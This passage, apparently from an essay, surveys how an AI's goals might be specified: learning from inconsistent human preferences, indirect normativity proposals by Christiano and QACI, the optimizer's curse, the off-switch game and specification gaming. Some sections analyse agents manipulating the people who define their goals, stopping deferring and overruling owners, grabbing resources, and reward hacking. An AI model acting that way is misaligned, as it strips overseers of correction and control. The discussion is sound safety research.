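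This can reverse a ranking even when most people get each comparison right. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. They prefer A to C only 60% of the time, because that difference is hard to see even though it is the largest. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting scores rank B above A, because B beats C far more often than A does.

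More votes would only make this wrong answer more precise. Xing also proves, much as Armstrong and Mindermann did, that any set of true values fits the votes under suitable assumptions about people's attention and default tendencies. Even if we know how much attention people pay, inattention increases the number of votes needed. If people are a tenth as sensitive to small differences between responses, it takes about a hundred times as many votes to tell which response is better.

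Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Patterns that no single score per model could explain made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from sampling noise. These patterns could come from uneven attention or from combining the votes of people with different tastes, and the data don't show which was responsible.

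Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who has to choose between two options they can't compare. The person may choose one today and the other tomorrow. An algorithm that assumes people can rank all options will treat this change as a mistake, even though the person's values don't settle the choice.

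### When a person's principles conflict

A person may also hold values that imply incompatible choices in the same situation, without realising it. The example here adapts an argument that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984 and uses three principles that many people find appealing.

Under *Addition*, a change is an improvement if it makes everyone who already exists better off and any extra people it creates have lives worth living. Under *Equality*, if two populations are the same size, the one with more total welfare, shared equally, is better. Under *Quality*, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is not better than a small one whose lives are excellent.

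Now compare three populations, where a welfare level above 0 means a life worth living.

| Population | Welfare | Total | Average | Best-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed | 10 people at 101 and 990 at 1 | 2,000 | 2 | 101 |
| Large | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 | 3 |

By Addition, Mixed is better than Small. By Equality, Large is better than Mixed. Large is therefore better than Small, which Quality denies. (This assumes that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.)

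Any two of the principles are compatible, but each pair allows a different goal:

- Without Quality, the goal could be to maximise total welfare, which favours Large.
- Without Equality, it could be to maximise the welfare of the best-off person, which favours Mixed.
- Without Addition, it could be to maximise average welfare, which favours Small.

Few people would adopt the second of these goals, but it is consistent with the two principles that remain.

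An agent can't avoid the choice by doing whatever the person's values entail, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. If Large is better than Small, then either Large is better than Small or the hospital should close. Quality implies that Large is not better than Small, so the hospital should close. An argument of the same form proves that it should stay open.

Nobody reasons like this, perhaps because people keep conflicting principles in separate fragments of belief and apply them on different occasions. But an agent that pursues a person's goals needs a rule for revising inconsistent principles.

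A cautious rule is to accept only the conclusions that follow no matter which principle we drop. This keeps the person's unrelated values intact and blocks the argument about the hospital, but it doesn't settle whether Large is better than Small. Another rule is to drop the principle the person holds least firmly. That gives an answer if the person is clearly more committed to some principles than to others, but someone who has just discovered the conflict may not be.

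Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains why it is hard to see how anyone could learn which ultimate goal to keep. AlphaZero learned to value its queen in chess because keeping the queen usually helped it win, and it would sacrifice the queen whenever that was the way to win. It could correct how much it valued the queen because it had a standard, winning, to judge by. Correcting an ultimate goal also seems to require a standard, but then that standard would already be the real ultimate goal.

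One way out is to give an agent a fixed goal that it doesn't fully understand. Petersen discusses Nick Bostrom's example of an agent whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. As the agent learns more about the envelope's contents, its beliefs about the goal change but the goal doesn't. This works if the values in the envelope are consistent, but if they are Addition, Equality and Quality, the agent could know every word and still not know what to do.

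### What a person would want after reflection

Several philosophers have proposed *full-information theories*, which hold that something is good for a person if they would want it after correcting their mistakes and learning the relevant facts. Richard Brandt's 1979 version counts the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the available information and to logic.

In 1986 Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual, uninformed self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would not need a drink himself, but he would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. In 1994 Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action, adding that fully rational people would try to make their desires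 coherent and would all arrive at the same ones.

These theories work well for a person who lacks a fact or has missed a consequence. But their ideal reasoner is nearly logically omniscient, and logical omniscience doesn't resolve an inconsistency. Someone who knew everything that Addition, Equality and Quality imply would know that they conflict, but still couldn't tell from logic alone which one to give up.

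John Rawls's idea of *reflective equilibrium*, from 1971, describes that kind of revision. A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and adjusts either when they clash, until everything fits together. Someone might accept Addition and Equality, notice that together they favour Large over Small, and then decide whether this is a surprising truth or a reason to reject one of them. This describes realistically how people think about ethics, but Armstrong and Mindermann include it among proposals they call "underdefined and disputed".

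Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to the goal of a powerful AI. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky calls contradictions within these wishes *muddle*, which would be a reason for the AI to do less.

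### Whether the result depends on the order of reflection

Suppose two people start with the same principles, and each considers them one at a time, rejecting any that conflicts with those already accepted. The first considers Quality last, rejects it, and could end up wanting to maximise total welfare. The second considers Addition last and could end up wanting to maximise average welfare. Neither has made a logical mistake.

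Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In a 1974 experiment, some people changed their minds about the rational answer to a decision problem after hearing an argument for the other answer.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that full-information theories face a deeper version of this problem. The informed person has to know what each life open to them would be like before they can compare those lives. But some lives can only be lived by someone who doesn't know about the others. Someone familiar with many ways of living can't find out what it is like to grow up in a traditional community and know nothing else. If the person experiences the lives in turn, the earlier ones will affect how the later ones feel. Having the person forget each life before starting the next avoids this, but they still have to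 recall and compare all the lives at the end.

Defenders of these theories can require less information. Lonnie needs to know only that he is dehydrated, and the order in which he learns about other drinks doesn't matter. This seems a good reply for everyday choices, but it is less convincing for choices between very different lives.

Reflective equilibrium also lets people reconsider what they accepted earlier, which a strict one-at-a-time procedure does not. This should make the result depend less on order, though it may not remove the dependence altogether. If fully rational people would agree, as Smith holds, that would solve the problem. But philosophers have known about Parfit's argument for more than forty years and still disagree about what to give up. Since none of them is fully rational, their disagreement is evidence against Smith's view but does not refute it.

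Yudkowsky proposes that the agent act only where the different results agree. This is sensible when doing nothing is safe. But when the agent has to choose between Small, Mixed and Large, the results do not agree on any of them.

### Whether the result has authority

Even if reflection had a single result, people might not see why they should follow it. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that becoming fully informed could change someone so much that they would no longer have any special reason to follow their informed self's wishes. The effect of information also depends on personality, so there may be no neutral way to inform people. For example, a nurse who loves the job might hear that a fully informed version of them would want them to leave it, and ask why the opinion of someone so different should matter.

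Railton's version helps a little, because the informed person acts as an adviser who wants what is best for the nurse as the nurse is now. But the advice still depends on what the adviser has come to care about.

A better reply is to allow only changes that the person would welcome. Lonnie would be glad to learn that he is dehydrated, which is why the informed Lonnie's advice has authority. The nurse might want to learn about the long-term effects of night shifts but not to become someone who no longer enjoys caring for people. Yudkowsky's reference to the people we wish we were has a similar purpose.

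Joe Carlsmith objected in 2021 that people's attitudes towards these changes may themselves be ill-informed or inconsistent. We could ask what attitudes they would have after reflection, but we would first have to choose a way of reflecting. This is like the regress that arises when an agent has to decide how long to spend deciding. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about which way is right, and thinks people may simply have to choose.

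An agent can still use imagined reflection to advise people. It could show someone that Addition, Equality and Quality conflict, describe where different ways of thinking about them lead, and leave the decision to that person. This seems the best use of the idea while the person is available and there is time to ask. A designer who must set an agent's goal in advance can't rely on asking, and might instead choose one process of reflection and define the goal as whatever that process would produce, as in a formal definition Paul Christiano proposed.

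## Goals defined by a computation nobody has run

*Indirect normativity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, means defining a goal by what some idealised process of reflection would conclude. Coherent extrapolated volition is an informal example. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the definition's author would judge that world to be after idealised reflection. The author can write this definition without knowing what the judgement would be. To make it exact, someone has to replace "idealised reflection" with a particular computation.

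### A brain and an unlimited computer

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines a goal using a computation with two parts. The first part, H, is a mathematical description of one person's brain. Nobody has such a description, so the definition includes brain scan data and specifies H by an exhaustive search for a model that explains the data. The second part, T, is an ideal computer with no limits on time or memory.

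The definition lets the simulated person use T for as long as they like. Christiano's post *formalizing value extrapolation* introduced the proposal to the website LessWrong and drew a long discussion of what might happen next. The person would probably start by making a pleasant place to work and some colleagues, such as copies of themselves or people from simulated Earths. After thinking for as long as they needed, they would output a single number, U. The agent's goal is to make U as high as possible.

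An agent could affect the output of the computation even though the computation is fixed, because the people inside it can simulate worlds like ours, find the agent in them and watch what it does before they choose the number. The simulated agent runs the same program as the real one, so the real agent can expect a higher number if it behaves in a way those people would approve of. They might, for example, reward it for replacing itself with a better kind of agent.

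Many things could go wrong inside the computation. If the person starts a program that never stops, the computation may produce no output. Christiano would let them safely run any program that takes less than, say, a million years, but they may need longer ones. Commenters worried that someone alone with unlimited computing power would become mentally ill or amuse themselves forever. They also worried that the person would object to simulating many Earths because some would be full of suffering. Christiano added that a person who realised they were hypothetical might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

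Christiano did not think the proposal was an adequate solution, and claimed only that it was the first precise goal that does not *obviously* lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursues it without restrictions. That is a low standard, but a precise definition lets critics point to the step that fails.

### Asking the question in a slightly different past

In 2023 Leake and Persson published a formal version of a related proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"). It relies on people in a slightly different history instead of a model of a brain.

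The designers first store a large, distinctive file on a computer. The mathematical definition covers every universe that a program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones, and identifies where the file appears in them. It then specifies how history would have gone if the file had instead contained a question, such as "return a good scoring of actions". In that history, people find the question, think about it and store an answer with a signature calculated from the question. The signature distinguishes their answer from everything else in that world.

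The definition treats the answer as a mathematical function that scores every available action between 0 and 1. The file may have several candidate locations, so the definition combines the scores from all of them, perhaps by averaging. The agent makes its best guess at which action scores highest and takes it. Leake and Persson also consider attackers who plant copies of the file to supply their own answers. As a defence, the definition favours the world-states closest in time to the start of the search.

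Leake and Persson did this work at Orthogonal, a research organisation that wants AI goals to be specified entirely in mathematics. Orthogonal argues that an AI's concepts may shift as it learns, so a goal that relies on the AI's concept of "happiness" could change its meaning, whereas a formula could not. It proposes that designers first find a goal that would lead an unbounded reasoner to act well, and then build a bounded agent that is good enough at pursuing it. Separating these steps is sensible, but it leaves most of the difficulty for the second, because an agent can be badly wrong about what a formula implies even when the formula's meaning is fixed.

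### Acting on a goal the agent cannot compute

An agent with either goal is logically uncertain about its own utility function. It has the full definition but can't run the computation, so it has to rely on credences about the output, as the executor of the will did with the digit of pi.

Suppose an agent has to give a house to either a hospital or a school. Its goal is to make the choice the house's owner would make after long reflection, and a computation like Christiano's defines that choice. The right choice has a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0. The agent's credence that the computation would output "hospital" is 0.7.

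The agent could act now, reason further or ask the owner. The owner hasn't done the reflecting either, but their answer today is evidence of what a simulation of them would eventually conclude.

| Option | Chance of choosing correctly | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the house to the hospital now | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Do a rough calculation first | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Ask the owner first | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
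| Settle the question completely | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Asking is best here. If the owner were travelling and the delay raised the penalty for asking to 0.25, the rough calculation would be best. If, in that case, the penalty for calculating also turned out to be more than 0.10, the agent should act without doing either.

Advice, like a partial calculation, is useful only if it could change the agent's choice. An adviser who is equally reliable whichever answer is correct must therefore be right more than 70% of the time to help this agent.

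The best choice depends on the stakes as well as the credence of 0.7. Suppose that choosing the hospital correctly is worth 1 and choosing the school correctly is worth 10. Giving the house to the hospital then has an expected utility of 0.7 and giving it to the school has 3, so an agent that had to act now should choose the school, even though the computation would probably select the hospital.

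An agent that cares only about U might also want far more computing power than people want it to have. One commenter on Christiano's proposal feared the agent would consume the universe's resources to work out its goal. Another thought it might do great damage in the meantime, because it would start acting before it had learned anything about human values. A third replied that if the agent could see that taking over the world would serve its goal, it could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That reply assumes the agent can reason about U at all, which is what critics of the proposal doubted most.

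### Whether an agent could make sense of the definition

Christiano argued that an agent doesn't need to run the computation to have well-founded beliefs about it. People can't run it either, but they can be fairly sure that it would give a low score to a world full of torture. If the agent can carry out any reasoning that people can, it will know this too.

A commenter replied with a thought experiment in which the definition contains only a cryptographic *hash* of the brain scans and an instruction to recover the scans by trying every possible file. A hash is a short code that is easy to calculate from a file but practically impossible to turn back into the file. If only one file fits the hash, U would be the same number as before. People would still be confident that torture scored badly, because they know whose brain was scanned, but nobody, including the agent, could work this out from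 the definition.

The defence was that the agent could notice that people predict one another well, and then borrow their models or ask them. The critic doubted that an agent could form a usable model of a person with the computing power it would probably have at first. The critic also wondered how the agent could ask about torture when nobody knows how to define the word formally.

The second doubt is less convincing now that language models discuss torture without a formal definition. The first part of the problem remains in a different form, because an agent that understands people well may still have to connect that understanding to a mathematical object. It must conclude that a particular exhaustive search over models of some scan data would find something that behaves like the person in the next room. An agent could be very good at acquiring money and influence without being good at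 this kind of reasoning. It would then be powerful but have almost no idea what its goal was.

Christiano came to take this seriously. Years later, when an early critic asked why the definition had changed, he said it was a basic concern he had about the 2012 version. A lesser concern was that the hypothetical people lived so differently from real people that they might reach different conclusions.

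### Building the goal from easier questions

The new definition appeared in a 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. It assumes that researchers can get an AI to answer plain questions about the future honestly, such as whether a person who looks well on camera really is well. The report uses these answers to build a judgement about the distant future that nobody today could make directly.

Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock a door tonight. Its owner compares the person they would be tomorrow if the door is locked with the person they would be if it isn't. One might have had dinner, for example, and the other missed it. The owner picks the one they would rather trust with later decisions. The AI then predicts whom the chosen person would pick from the people in the futures it is considering, and so on down a long chain. The last person in the chain has had time to become much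 wiser, and the AI chooses tonight's action by predicting how much that person would like it.

No AI could predict in detail what the last person would think, but according to the report, it only has to keep people safe and acquire resources they can later use as they see fit. An AI competing for power would already have to predict which actions lead to influence, and how future copies of itself would use that influence. The additional work is to understand what people mean by being safe, which should be easier than predicting the result of an exhaustive search.

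This is an improvement, though it has gaps. The chain could lead to an unfamiliar world that the AI considers very unlikely, where skill at gaining power in likely worlds would not help it predict people. Christiano's answer was to choose delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist. Each link may also introduce small errors. The report accepts this risk because people already run it, since everyone's choices today affect what kind of person they will be tomorrow. That is fair, but people don't usually have a powerful optimiser acting on the result.

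### Influencing the answer

An agent might make U high by influencing the process that produces U, rather than by doing what people would want on reflection. In the 2012 version, the simulated people may simulate the agent in turn, so its decisions affect what they see. The agent might use this to get them to adopt a standard that is easy to satisfy. It could do so without physical contact if it accurately predicted how they would respond to it. The commenter who raised this problem thought it was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

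One defence is to give the process no input from the agent and for the people inside never to run the agent. But if they ignored the agent at every stage, the final number wouldn't depend on what the agent did, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another. A more workable rule is that the people first decide how to score the agent's behaviour, without looking at the agent, and a program then applies their standard, so that the agent controls its score but not the standard. Christiano wanted to leave the people free to relax this rule once they understood the agent well enough, which puts a lot of trust in their judgement about when that is.

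In the 2021 version the people are real, so the agent could manipulate them in ordinary ways. It might find it easier to produce a future owner who is delighted with everything than to earn the money the owner needs. The report proposes having people from one possible future judge a different one, so that making the people in a future easy to please doesn't improve that future's score. However, the judges may have different preferences from the people whose lives they are judging.

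Manipulation by someone else is harder to detect. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paper clips picks a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the viewer decides to devote their life to making them, without ever noticing anything wrong. But the viewer might have seen many other advertisements that they would have found equally acceptable beforehand, and after almost any of those they would have considered the paper clips a bad outcome. The AI can therefore average over these alternatives and discount the unusual conclusion.

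Averaging can also give the wrong answer. In the report's example, an AI considers many possible mixtures of gases for people to breathe. If most of them slowly drove people mad, the average conclusion would be a mad one, and sane conclusions would look like outliers. The AI therefore also needs a reason to favour conditions like those people are adapted to. It might not need to know much human biology for that, but it would need to know which changes could matter.

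### What search does to uncertain estimates

An agent with unbiased but uncertain estimates of U can still overestimate the value of the plan it chooses, because it picks the plan with the highest estimate. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, all with a true value of 0. Each estimate has an independent error from a standard normal distribution, so about two-thirds of the errors are between −1 and 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2 on average, so the agent will expect about 3.2 from a plan whose true value is 0.

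Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. It gets worse as the search grows, since the best of 10 such plans appears to be worth 1.5 and the best of a million appears to be worth 4.9. A more powerful agent can consider more plans, so it will overestimate the value of its chosen plan by more unless its estimates also improve.

The remedy is to discount each estimate using a prior, which here means the agent's credences, before it evaluates any plans, about how their true values vary. Suppose the true values have a standard normal distribution, as the errors do. Because the two vary equally, half of any estimate's distance from 0 is error on average, so the agent should halve each estimate. The highest of 1,000 estimates will be about 4.6. The agent halves this to 2.3, which is also the average true value of the plan it picks.

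Selection no longer causes a bias because the discounted figure is the average true value of all plans with that estimate, and the agent picks its plan using only the estimates. In the original case, where every plan was worth 0, an agent that knew this would discount every estimate to 0.

Discounting can also change which plan is best. Suppose true values again have a standard normal distribution, and the agent has two leading candidates.

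| Plan | Estimate | Typical size of error | Discounted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Strange | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |

The strange plan looks three times as good mainly because the agent knows so little about it. An agent that ignored this would keep choosing the plans it understood least.

All of this requires a well-calibrated prior. If the agent assumes that true values vary as much as the errors when every plan is actually worth 0, it will expect 1.6 from the plan it ranks highest and still get 0.

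A bounded agent probably could not have a calibrated prior about U. Forecasters become calibrated by finding out how their predictions turned out. Logical inductors become calibrated only in the limit, and they too learn from questions that get settled. Nobody will ever run the computation that defines U, so the agent would never find out the true value of any plan.

The agent could practise on smaller questions. For instance, it could predict what people will think about a plan after a month of discussion, wait a month and check. With enough cases it would learn how large its errors usually are, but it would have to assume that its errors about a thousand years of reflection follow the same pattern. The search also picks out plans unlike any it has practised on. Practice would probably justify *some* discount, and a larger one for strange plans, but it would not show that the discount was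 large enough.

A designer could also limit the search or make the agent check its preferred plan with a person before acting. The check works only if the agent has a reason to take the person's answer into account.

### When asking stops being worthwhile

The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors introduced in 2016, is a simple model of that reason. A robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or propose the plan to a person who can allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever the person wants, but isn't sure what that is.

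Suppose the plan is worth 1 if the person would want it and −1 if not, and the robot's credence that they would want it is 0.7. Carrying out the plan has an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, and doing nothing has 0. If the person always judges correctly, deferring has an expected utility of 0.7, because the person allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

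But people make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly one time in ten, deferring is worth 0.6, which is still better than acting. If they are wrong four times in ten, deferring is worth 0.3, and the robot does better by acting.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the robot learns what the person wants. The person first sends it a set of choices, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter they prefer. The person is a bounded agent whose judgement includes some random error, so they are more likely to choose wrongly when two options are close in value. From these choices the robot estimates the person's utility function and how uncertain that estimate is.

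Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is always optimal if the robot is uncertain and the person is perfectly rational. If the person is boundedly rational and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is never optimal. If the person is boundedly rational and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the size of the person's errors and the robot's uncertainty. If communicating carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

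Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 imperfect choices. A robot that used only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. They conclude that designers should avoid models with no measure of uncertainty. That advice seems sound, but they count any robot that doesn't defer as having disabled its switch, though a robot might act without asking and still leave the switch working. Their model also treats mistakes as random, as Boltzmann rationality does, although failures of reasoning are systematic.

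Uncertainty about what people want gives an agent only a temporary reason to defer to them, because a capable agent will reduce that uncertainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once the agent has learned all it can from people about what they want, it has nothing more to gain from letting them overrule it.

Asking can become worthless before the agent is certain. If the owner of the house is right 90% of the time, asking is worthless as soon as the agent's credence in one answer passes 0.9. An agent with a credence of 0.95 in the hospital would still choose the hospital after the owner said "school". Similarly, a robot in the off-switch game should stop deferring to a person who is right 90% of the time when its credence that the plan is good passes 0.9.

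When a computation defines the goal, the agent can get there by thinking, so designers can't preserve its deference by restricting what it observes.

A defender of indirect normativity could say that the agent should overrule the owner if it knows better than the owner what they would want on reflection. But this assumes that the definition is right. Suppose the brain scans contained an error, so that H describes someone slightly more callous than the owner. Because the agent's goal depends on H rather than on the owner, an agent that had worked out exactly what H would say could agree that the owner's protests were sincere and well informed, and still ignore them.

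The designer could make the agent uncertain about which definition is right, but the agent would then need a standard for choosing between them. Once it had worked out what that standard implied, it would again have no reason to defer. The 2021 proposal does better for a while because its goal depends on choices that real people have yet to make. An agent that can't predict those choices has good reason to keep people safe and able to make them, but that reason weakens as its predictions improve.

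An agent may also stop deferring too soon. Suppose it picks the plan that looks best out of many, doesn't lower its estimate of that plan enough to allow for this selection, and is 95% confident in judgements that are right only 80% of the time. It will overrule an owner who is right 90% of the time, and so serve its own goal less well. More experience would normally correct this overconfidence, but here the agent would have to check its judgements against the output of a computation that nobody can run.

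## Written objectives whose authors cannot foresee every implication

A designer who distrusts goals defined by a computation nobody can run could instead write the objective in plain terms and check every line. That makes it easier to understand, but someone who understands every line may still not know which plan best satisfies the objective.

### Reading an objective without knowing its best plan

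Suppose an agent can either leave a building's 300 switches alone or set each one on or off. Its objective gives 1 point for leaving them alone, 2 points for any setting that meets a list of conditions, and nothing for any other setting. Each condition is as simple as "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 203 is on". Touching the switches is dangerous, so the designers want to know whether the highest-scoring plan involves touching them.

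Finding out whether any setting meets all the conditions at once is a standard NP-hard problem, so there is probably no fast method that works for every list of conditions. There are 2^300 settings, or about 2×10^90. A computer that had checked a billion billion settings a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

The designers are also more likely to get a clear answer if the objective is bad. A single setting that meets all the conditions proves that the best plan touches the switches, and anyone can check it. If no setting does, there may be no short proof of that. (A debate about whether a program always obeys a rule has the same asymmetry.)

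Objectives written as unrestricted programs can be worse. Suppose an agent runs a hospital and scores 1 point for keeping it open indefinitely. Closing it after n days scores 2 points if a thousand 7s in a row appear within the first n digits of pi, and 0 otherwise. Anyone with enough time can work out the score of any particular plan. But the best plan is to close the hospital after enough days if pi contains such a run and to keep it open if not, and nobody has proved whether pi contains one.

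We can replace the search through pi with any program, so that closing the hospital after n days scores 2 if the program finishes within n steps. A general method for determining whether the best plan closes the hospital would also determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so whether the best plan closes the hospital is *undecidable* in general, however fast computers become.

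### Choosing an objective that people can check

These results are about whole classes of objectives, and designers don't have to pick a hard one. If each condition mentions only two switches, a computer can tell almost at once whether any setting meets every condition, even with 2×10^90 possible settings. For example, the condition "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off" means that if switch 4 is off, switch 17 must be off too. The computer follows chains of these forced choices. If it finds a switch that must be off if it is on, and must be on if it is off, no setting works; otherwise, at least one does.

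Even with three switches per condition, programs often solve much longer lists when the conditions have a helpful structure. Despite Turing's theorem, programmers can still prove that a particular program finishes, and they can write programs in a way that makes the proof easy. So the general results don't rule out checking a well-chosen objective.

The difficulty can also come from the world, which designers don't choose. Suppose the objective gives 2 points for lighting a certain lamp, and the building's wiring lights it only when the switches meet all the conditions. The objective is now simple, but its best plan is as hard to find as before. A rule against touching the switches would help more than a simpler objective, because the designers can see that the rule excludes every dangerous plan without finding the best one. But they can write this rule only if they already know that the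 switches are dangerous.

### Plans the author never considered

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *unforeseen maximum* for cases where the highest-scoring plan is one the author never thought of. The author imagines some plans, sees that the objective ranks them sensibly, and approves the objective. The agent then searches more widely and finds a plan that scores higher. This differs from the optimizer's curse because the agent's estimates may be perfectly accurate.

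Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for an agent that seeks out observations it can't yet predict but can quickly learn to compress, which sounds like curiosity. But the agent could score better by building devices that encrypt very regular data, watching the apparently random output, and then revealing the key. Bill Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happy faces and voices and then having an agent produce as many as possible. The easiest way to do that is to make huge numbers of tiny machines that imitate happy people. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

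Soares explains these failures with Stuart Russell's point that when an objective depends on only some of the things an agent can change, the agent will often push the others to extremes. Suppose an agent schedules 480 minutes of a doctor's time at a clinic, and its objective counts patients seen. The objective's author compares 20-minute and 15-minute appointments, which allow 24 and 32 patients, and reasonably prefers the shorter ones. The agent chooses one-minute appointments so that the doctor sees 480 patients.

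The author could add a minimum of ten minutes per patient. The agent would then see 48 patients for exactly ten minutes each, whatever was wrong with them. Soares objects to this kind of patching because it blocks one bad way to score highly while the agent keeps searching for others, even when the designers believe they have blocked them all.

A search can satisfy a written objective in a way that the people who wrote it did not foresee. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an algorithm to evolve a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. If the search had run in a simulation that included only the features people thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator.

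Soares concludes that specifying valuable goals by hand is "difficult if not impossible". This conclusion depends on an undefended assumption that human values have many parts and that leaving one out can destroy most of the value. It also depends on the agent pushing its objective as far as it can. Soares calls limited optimisation a promising alternative but doesn't pursue it. Even without these assumptions, the examples show that an author can't approve an objective just by checking the plans that come to mind.

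Soares prefers to have machines learn values from labelled examples, as they learn to recognise cats. But the examples can have the same gaps as a written objective. People might label scenes of happiness and suffering but leave out a machine that imitates happiness, because that case seems too obvious to mention. The system could ask about doubtful cases, but it might spend a week asking about wind patterns and ask whether brains matter only after people had stopped paying attention. A current language model would probably not choose its questions so badly, but it could still fail to ask about something nobody had ever discussed.

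An objective can also fail because the people who wrote it lacked the relevant concepts. In another of Soares's examples, programmers want a machine to make diamond, which they define by how carbon atoms bond. The machine then develops a better physics based on protons, neutrons and electrons. If it can't tell that a nucleus with six protons belongs to a carbon atom, it will find no diamond anywhere and have no preference between outcomes it considers likely. Its choices will then depend on the tiny chance that indivisible carbon atoms exist somewhere.

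### Contracts with gaps

People who hire others have long faced a similar problem. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compared an AI's objective to an *incomplete contract*, which doesn't specify what to do in every situation. Contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee or describe everything that might happen, and because courts can't verify some of what the parties could describe.

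Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and finds a vase in its path. A human worker's contract wouldn't mention the vase either, but the worker would walk around it. Law, custom and common sense supply the missing terms for the worker, whereas a robot with only the reward has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think designers need to give machines a substitute for these institutions, as well as better objectives. Economists have also studied who should have the right to decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation, and designers have to answer that question too.

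Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that a contract can sometimes work well even when the parties cannot describe in advance what it will cover. Suppose a hospital hires an engineer to develop a machine that nobody can yet describe. The machine will cost $5 million to build, and it is equally likely to be worth $10 million or $4 million to the hospital. The two sides can agree now that the engineer will build it only if it turns out to be worth $10 million. Once they can describe the machine, they report its value, under penalties that give both a reason to be honest. They do as well as if they had foreseen every detail of the design.

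Maskin and Tirole show that unforeseen contingencies need not matter if the parties to a contract can foresee how good or bad the outcomes might be for them and how likely each payoff is. The parties must also be able to recognise the payoffs later and commit to the contract.

Bounded parties sometimes meet the first condition. The person who wrote the will couldn't foresee the digit of pi, but knew both possible outcomes and how likely each was. The managers who wrote conflicting admission rules don't meet the condition, because the conflict never occurred to them and they had no reason to give any probability to the harm it would cause. Someone who writes an objective with an unforeseen maximum is in the same position. The theorem therefore helps only people who know what they are uncertain about.

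### What agreement would require

Nayebi asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree about a set of objectives. In this model, each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The participants start with different credences about the state and exchange messages about the scores they expect. They agree when, with high probability, any two participants' expected scores are within ε of each other on every objective.

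Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and starting credences, N members must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε) to agree on M objectives to within ε, whatever method they use and even if they have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the group size quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set.

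This bound is too small to support that conclusion on its own. For 1,000 objectives, 10 members and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 660,000 bits, ignoring an unspecified constant. That is less data than a typical digital photograph contains. The total becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives is extremely large.

Another of Nayebi's bounds is more worrying. It covers methods in which the members first reconcile their starting credences and each message changes beliefs only gradually. For these methods, the number of bits can also grow in proportion to the number of possible states, and a building with 300 switches has about 2×10^90 states.

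For bounded members, Nayebi's guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. Even two members who start with the same credences, and need to agree only loosely about one objective, might take around 10^(10^13) steps. This is an upper limit for one method, so they may not need that long. But Nayebi also proves that members who learn about one another only by sampling can need about a million samples to detect a difference of one in a million between their credences.

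Nayebi infers that *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable when there are many possible states and few samples. The theorem supports a narrower claim, that sampling will miss some rare states. For reward hacking to follow, an agent would also have to find those states and have a reason to exploit them. Methods that use the structure of an objective, as heuristic estimators are meant to, might also find problems that sampling misses. Nayebi's advice to concentrate checks on the states that matter most for safety is sensible whether or not reward hacking is inevitable.

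The model idealizes its members by assuming that they all report honestly and that even the bounded ones can score any state they consider. But a hospital manager may not be able to say how good an outcome is, even with a full description of it. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the group is right, since everyone could overlook the same consequence.

### Stress-testing a specification

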